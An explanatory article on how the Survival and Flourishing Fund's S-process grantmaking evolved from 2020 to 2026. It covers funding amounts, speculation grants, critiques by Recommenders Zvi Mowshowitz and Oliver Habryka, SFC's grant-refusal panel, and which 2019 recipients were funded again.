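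## How the design held up in later rounds, 2020 to 2026

By the second half of 2021, SFF had a rule against Recommenders funding applicants they had close ties to. Recommenders declared their conflicts of interest at the start of a round, and the group voted on each one.

Other parts of the 2019 procedure lasted longer. In the second half of 2020, Recommenders still filled in a spreadsheet and could still veto a grant's public endorsement, according to the fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020). That round had a third Funder, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, who gave $250,000 to five organisations. Tallinn also supported all five, so McCaleb added money but no new recipients.

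By the first half of 2022, an app had replaced the spreadsheet. It showed where Recommenders disagreed most, which helped them choose what to discuss. Asterisks marking public disagreement had also replaced the veto by then. The only asterisk on the list from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) was beside $100,000 for the Earth Law Center, one of the 2019 recipients.

In 2024 SFF added the Initiative Committee, which makes grants without waiting for applications. The committee therefore could not have chosen the six recipients in the third quarter of 2019.

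The amount of money grew much faster than the procedure changed. The figures up to 2024 come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, and those in the last two rows come from later notices.

| Round | SFF's estimate ($ million) | Result ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019-Q4 | 1–2 | 2.01 |
| 2020, first half | 0.8–1.5 | 1.82 |
| 2020, second half | 2.5–3 | 3.63 |
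| 2021, first half | 9–10 | 9.76 |
| 2021, second half | 8–12 | 9.61 |
| 2022, first half | 5–10 | 8.06 |
| 2022, second half | 8 | 10 |
| 2023, first half | 10 | 21 |
| 2023, second half | 9–21 | 21.29 |
| 2024 | 5–15 | 19.86 |
| 2025 | 10–20 | 34.92 |
| 2026, main round | 14–28 | 63.64 |

The result for late 2023 includes $9.62 million from Lightspeed Grants, a parallel round that Oliver Habryka helped start and that had its own Recommenders. Tallinn was the largest Funder of both rounds.

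No round ended below SFF's estimate. The Funders may have held back money from particular Recommenders after previewing the grants, but overall they usually gave more than planned. SFF may have kept its estimates low to avoid disappointing applicants.

### Speculation grants

A round takes six to eight months, too long for a charity that is about to run out of money. In 2022 SFF gave about 20 volunteers, called "Speculators", a combined budget of about $4 million for faster grants, according to its *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*. By February 2025 there were about 40 Speculators, with about $20 million between them. One Speculator can approve a grant alone, sometimes within a week. The charity keeps the grant even if the next S-process round recommends less, and receives the difference if the round recommends more.

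The round also determines how much the Speculator can give away next. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* gives the example of Alice, who has $200,000 and approves a $50,000 grant. Based on the Recommenders' curves, that grant is later judged to be worth as much as $33,000 would be if every dollar were as valuable as the round's best dollar. Tallinn chooses a total for replenishing budgets that equals three times this measure of value, so Alice gets $99,000 back and now has $249,000.

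A Speculator who wants a bigger budget should therefore guess what the next Recommenders will like. This rewards agreement with the evaluators, whereas the S-process was meant to give room to individual judgement. Speculators can still back something unpopular, but doing so reduces their future budgets.

Speculation grants also became the usual way into a round. Only applicants who have received one are guaranteed consideration, although a Recommender can occasionally add another applicant. A charity that none of the 40 Speculators knows must now persuade one of them to be sure that a Recommender will look at its application.

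### A Recommender's account of 2021

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz served as a Recommender in the round for the second half of 2021, which distributed $9.6 million. He praised his colleagues for trying to find the right answers instead of gaming the system. But he thought they had far too little time for the sums involved, and that some six- and seven-figure grants rested on remarkably little investigation.

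One of his complaints was that the curves rewarded large requests. By default they were straight lines. If a line falls from *v* at the first dollar to zero at *m* dollars, a Recommender who stops when the next dollar is worth *c* gives *m* × (1 − *c*/*v*). Suppose the first dollar to each of two charities is worth 10, and the Recommender stops at 5. A charity that can use $100,000 gets $50,000, and one that can use $1 million gets $500,000.

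Recommenders could bend the line to correct for this, but Mowshowitz thought they had not done so nearly enough. He regretted giving too little to the Topos Institute, a 2019 recipient, and blamed the default curves and the institute's modest request.

He also thought the round had more money than good applications. Recommenders could choose "hold", a fictitious applicant that represented keeping the money for a later round. If any one Recommender had controlled the whole sum, they would have returned a substantial part to the Funders. Together they spent nearly all of it, because each found different applicants acceptable. An applicant therefore needed only one Recommender who preferred funding it to holding the money, and a Recommender's excitement mainly affected the size of the grant.

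Personal networks also mattered. People in the effective altruism movement were more likely to know that they should apply, and Recommenders short of time relied on what they or their friends already thought of a group. Most of the money went to organisations with explicit effective altruism branding, although SFF has no formal connection to the movement. Being too close to a Recommender could also hurt an applicant. Mowshowitz had to recuse himself from the application of Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, and believed this cost Lightcone a lot of money.

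The bias towards large requests comes from the curves. Under the formula, a charity that can use ten times as much money as another gets ten times as much, wherever the Recommender stops. SFF never published the 2019 curves, so it is unclear how strongly this bias affected that round.

The low bar for funding comes from the larger sums combined with the 2019 rule that one supporter is enough. Under the formula, an applicant with a first-dollar value of 2 gets nothing if the Recommender's money runs out at a marginal value of 5, but gets half of everything it could use if the money lasts down to 1. The six Recommenders in 2021 directed an average of about $1.6 million each, nearly five times as much as in late 2019. The influence of networks depends much less on the formula or the budget, and the 2019 circle was at least as close-knit as the later ones.

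Mowshowitz also strongly objected to one grant that went through anyway. He suggested letting Recommenders enter negative values, visible to everyone, for harmful grants, and starting by funding the organisations that most Recommenders would support on their own. He also wanted SFF to hire people to investigate applicants before the Recommenders began.

SFF had already planned to let Recommenders enter any falling curve instead of choosing among the three settings. SFF later added the synthetic mean Recommender, which partly addressed the concern about broadly supported applicants and directed $3.58 million in 2025. SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) does not mention negative values.

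SFF also tried to widen the range of evaluators. From 2024 it ran separate Freedom and Fairness Tracks, whose Recommenders looked especially for work to counter concentrated power and to spread AI's benefits. Mowshowitz joined the Freedom Track in 2024 and again in 2025. For 2026 SFF added rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, each with specialist Recommenders.

The 2025 round departed from the planned balance between tracks. The three Freedom Recommenders directed $13.99 million against an estimate of $2–4 million, an average of about $4.7 million each. The three Fairness Recommenders directed only $1.8 million, an average of $0.6 million each. Under the S-process, a gap of this size probably reflects how much Tallinn chose to rely on each Recommender.

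### Habryka's criticisms and SFF's explanation

In the 2026 conversation Chen published, Habryka was proud of the mechanism he had helped build but thought SFF's caution and strong opinions about grants were holding it back. He complained that applicants had to fill in overlapping forms and could lose a grant by missing an answer. Chen, a past applicant, also found the process exceptionally complicated, though he liked that SFF's grants came without restrictions and that speculation grants arrived fairly quickly.

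Habryka also objected to asking every Recommender to read every application. He would have let them specialise, so that someone who knew nothing about biological defence could skip those proposals. The fund's written rule for 2026 was less demanding than he suggested. It required Recommenders to skim each application that had received a speculation grant, but not to evaluate it fully. Skimming hundreds of applications still takes time, and it doesn't solve the problem of judging an unfamiliar field.

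His most serious complaint was about the organisers' power. By his account, SFF had stopped speculation grants to all advocacy organisations after about 25 groups had been led to expect money. He guessed that $3 million to $10 million was involved. He also criticised a rule that permanently barred applicants for anything resembling advocacy of violence, even in a joke. He thought the rule would make people afraid to speak.

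The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) gives SFF's side and does not mention Habryka. Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the companion company that handles some of the grants, takes responsibility for the effects of the grants it helps make. It therefore reserves the right to refuse a grant, most likely when it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits. In 2026 it asked a panel of outside organisations for their opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants. Early messages to Speculators and Recommenders said the panel could approve or veto grants, but it only advised SFC, which made the decisions. SFC later called this a miscommunication, and its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, took responsibility for it.

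Ashkie has also written a broader update, *What to Expect from SFC*, on the company's approach to risk and its planned software improvements. SFC expects to refuse more grants if AI makes the world more chaotic, and fewer if things calm down.

SFC's right to refuse is hard to dispute, since nobody should have to carry out a grant they think is dangerous. But in practice it is a stronger power than the 2019 veto, which only kept a grant off the public list. Tallinn could still pay a rejected charity some other way, but a charity counting on quick money might not be able to wait.

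The choice of advisers is another weakness. Three of the four publicly named organisations on the panel (the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation) received recommendations in the 2026 main round. They know the field well, but they also compete in it for money and influence. SFC usually tells Speculators and Recommenders how many opinions were positive or negative, but it shows individual answers only to its staff and the Funders, so applicants cannot check who objected.

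SFF's main round was open to advocacy groups. SFF recommended nearly $1.5 million for PauseAI Global, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development.

Habryka wanted his own platform to have quarterly rounds and more donors. Lightcone Commons, run by his organisation, has since decided its first grants, and donors can join without committing money in advance. Habryka therefore had a competitor's reasons to criticise SFF, but Lightcone also depends on SFF's goodwill, having received the largest combined recommendation of the 2026 main round.

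### The 2026 round and the recipients of 2019

SFF had announced Tallinn as the only Funder for 2026, but the final list also includes the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who had given for years through Open Philanthropy. The amounts on the list total about $34 million from Tallinn and $29 million from Moskovitz. Tallinn's share alone exceeded the $14–28 million estimate.

About $9 million of Tallinn's share is in matching pledges, which he pays only if other donors give too. SFF introduced these in 2025 to make charities less dependent on a single source of funding, and the algorithm favoured applicants who accepted them. SFF has also published recommendations for donations beyond Tallinn's, as in its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). These give donors who took no part in the round the preview that Funders get.

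Seven of the 22 organisations funded in 2019 are on the 2026 list, counting Lightcone Infrastructure as the successor to LessWrong 2.0.

| Organisation | Tallinn | Tallinn's matching pledge | Moskovitz | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $178,000 | $493,000 | $3,011,000 | $3,682,000 |
| ALLFED | $19,000 | $92,000 | $562,000 | $673,000 |
| Topos Institute | $6,000 | $418,000 | $219,000 | $643,000 |
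| The Future Society | $42,000 | $150,000 | $277,000 | $469,000 |
| AI Impacts | $112,000 | – | $239,000 | $351,000 |
| Modeling Cooperation | $2,000 | – | $106,000 | $108,000 |
| Center for Applied Rationality | $5,000 | – | – | $5,000 |

Even a useful charity gets little from the S-process if it already has enough money or asks for little, so this table does not show that Lightcone was a good choice in 2019 and CFAR a bad one. The other 15 organisations may have been turned down or may not have applied.

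Returning to the list is also easier than it looks when one supporter is enough. Suppose each Recommender independently has a 10 per cent chance of liking an applicant enough to fund it. The chance that at least one does is 47 per cent with six Recommenders and 72 per cent for the same applicant with twelve, as in 2025.

In practice Recommenders influence each other, and some serve repeatedly. Habryka served in 2019, 2020 and 2021. Mowshowitz was enthusiastic about ALLFED and Topos in 2021 and returned as a Recommender in 2024 and 2025. In 2025 ALLFED, Topos, The Future Society and Modeling Cooperation received recommendations totaling $652,000, of which $643,000 came from the three Freedom Recommenders. Moskovitz's support in 2026 is not an independent check either, because he used the same evaluation process as Tallinn.

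When the evaluators change, the results can change sharply. In late 2021, Mowshowitz doubted that the Laboratory for Social Minds at Carnegie Mellon could carry out its plans, and he thought the Charter Cities Institute's work did not fit SFF's mission. In the next round, SFF recommended $244,000 for the laboratory and $261,000 for the institute. SFF's recommendation for ALLFED rose from $30,000 in 2025 to $673,000 in 2026. ALLFED's needs may have changed, but its past achievements are very unlikely to have grown that much in a year.

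SFF's announcements from 2019 to 2025 include no evaluation of what the 2019 grants achieved. Mowshowitz's 2021 examination of ALLFED may be the most detailed public scrutiny of a 2019 recipient's claims. ALLFED had averaged experts' estimates of the yearly chance of nuclear war and applied the average to every year. But each year without a war is evidence for the lower estimates, so the average should fall over time. Someone had pointed out the error, but ALLFED had not corrected it.

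Mowshowitz made his own calculation and still thought ALLFED was well worth funding, though the episode probably reduced its grant. After he published his criticism, he spent several hours on the phone with ALLFED's Dave Denkenberger, and ALLFED corrected the estimate. His calculation supported ALLFED's case for more money, but it forecast what the work might do in a catastrophe and did not measure what the 2019 grant had bought.
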